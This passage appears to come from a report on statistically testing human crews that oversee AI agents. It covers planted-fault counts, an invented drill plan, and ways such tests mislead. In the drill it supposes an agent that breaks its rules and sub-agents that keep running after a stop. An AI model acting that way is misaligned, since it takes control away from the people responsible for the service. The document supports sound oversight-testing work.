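Suppose a crew's true catch rate is p and its successes are independent. It will catch n planted faults in a row with probability pⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, the assessor needs enough faults that a crew at exactly 90% would catch them all no more than 5% of the time:

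0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The crew must therefore catch 29 out of 29. By the same calculation, a catch rate of 99% requires them to catch 299 out of 299. Allowing a few misses makes the test longer.

| Catch rate to show | Faults needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Good crews often fail the shortest test, which requires them to catch 29 faults in a row. A crew that catches 95% of faults on average has only a 23% chance of passing it, but a 41% chance of passing a test with 61 faults and two permitted misses. The assessor must choose the number of faults and permitted misses beforehand, because adding faults until a crew passes would let weak crews through.

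These numbers make it impractical to prove high reliability for rare, severe events. At one full drill a month, 29 drills take nearly two and a half years and 299 take about 25, by which time the agents and the staff will have changed. Wang and Pinto cite a prediction that a self-driving car would have to cover billions of miles to establish its safety statistics. They see simulation as a way to reduce field testing, but simulation needs a model of the human operator, which is hard to build.

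Adding a second check does not avoid the problem. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of faults would together catch 99%, but the assessor has to show that the second catches 90% of what the first misses. This takes 29 faults that the first check has missed, and because it misses only one in ten, the assessor has to plant about 290.

Even 299 successes are evidence only about faults like those in the test, and severe accidents often involve combinations of faults that nobody thought to include. If an organisation could not survive one wrong deletion in a hundred, it should not rely on people to catch them. It needs a protection that works when people fail, such as keeping deleted data until someone has checked the result. Tests can still reveal weaknesses in how people handle severe events, and a single failure may be enough to show that a procedure does not work.

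### A test plan for the invented group

Suppose five crews of three take turns to run the service around the clock. The details below are invented.

| | Planted referrals | Simulator trial | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 29 different dangerous requests for each crew | 30 wrong actions that agents do not refer to anyone | An agent on a spare server that breaks its rules |
| When | One a shift, spread over day and night, half of them late in the shift | 4 a.m., after two quiet hours, with ten referrals suddenly waiting | Once every three months, at night or on a weekend |
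| Who | Every crew during normal work | All five crews at minimum staffing, six faults each | Whoever is on shift |
| Success | The crew rejects the request | The crew reverses the action within ten minutes | The crew stops the agent and everything it started within ten minutes |

The dangerous requests should include deletions without a working backup, changes aimed at the wrong server, plans whose steps are harmful only when combined, and actions the agents have never taken before. Someone who did not design the referral rules should write these requests.

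Planting one fault a shift raises the share of wrong referrals from about 1% to 1.3%, so faults remain nearly as rare as in normal work. Each crew works about four shifts a week, so it would get through the 29 planted faults in seven weeks. Showing a 99% catch rate would take a crew about 16 months. Each reviewer will see only about ten of the 29 faults, which is far too few to rank individuals.

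A crew that misses none of its 29 planted faults has shown a catch rate of at least 90% for faults of this kind. If it misses seven or more, the assessor can conclude that its catch rate is below 90%, because a crew at 90% would miss that many only about 2% of the time. With one to six misses, the test is inconclusive. Since the crew is supposed to protect the service, the organisation should not rely on it for irreversible actions until it has passed a longer test.

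The same limits work for the 30 simulator faults taken together, but the assessor should also look at each crew. A crew that catches half of faults on average has less than a 2% chance of catching all six, while one that catches 80% has about a one in four chance.

With the response times assumed earlier, about 7% of reversals come too late even if the crews notice every fault and nobody has to wait in a queue. The crews would have only about a 13% chance of completing all 30 reversals in time. Telling them to try harder is unlikely to help. The organisation would have to give them more time or let software pause the agents.

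The assessor should also limit false stops, for example to 5% of harmless referrals, or about two an hour. A crew that passes only by exceeding this limit has not shown that it can tell good actions from bad ones. A colleague can check afterwards whether the crew stayed within the limit by examining the genuine requests it rejected.

If the crew in a drill correctly decides to stop an agent but lacks the access to do so, or the agent's sub-agents keep running, the crew does not control that agent. After even one such failure, the organisation should suspend the agent until the crew can stop both it and its sub-agents.

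### How such tests mislead

People usually pay more attention when they know they are being tested. The NRC warns that crews may want to excel because somebody is watching, and that test staff can unintentionally give hints. It also notes that a simulator may not reproduce the conflict between safety and production. For example, pausing a simulated payment system delays no real customers, so a crew may do it more readily in a trial than in real operation. Comparing response times in announced and unannounced tests of similar difficulty would show how much of a crew's speed depends on advance notice.

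Reviewers also score highly on faults they have seen before. They learn what test cases look like and tell their colleagues, so an organisation should keep replacing the cases. Scoring a fault's first appearance separately from later ones would help to distinguish recognition from skill. If scores improve only on repeated faults, reviewers have probably learned to recognise the test cases.

Managers often prefer to hold tests in quiet periods, when an interruption does the least harm. In the earlier queue calculation, the share of reviews that take longer than ten minutes rises from about 5% at 30 referrals an hour to 42% at 54. A test on a slow morning could therefore miss the main reason the crew fails on a busy one. The assessor should record the backlog when each fault appears and report the results for busy periods separately.

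Scores also become less informative when people's pay or jobs depend on them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results on planted images. This gives screeners a reason to learn the images or reject more bags, either of which can raise the score without making passengers safer. An organisation can protect against this by keeping a second measure that doesn't affect pay, such as results from unannounced drills. If the score on planted faults rises while the drill results stay the same, the improvement is probably not real.
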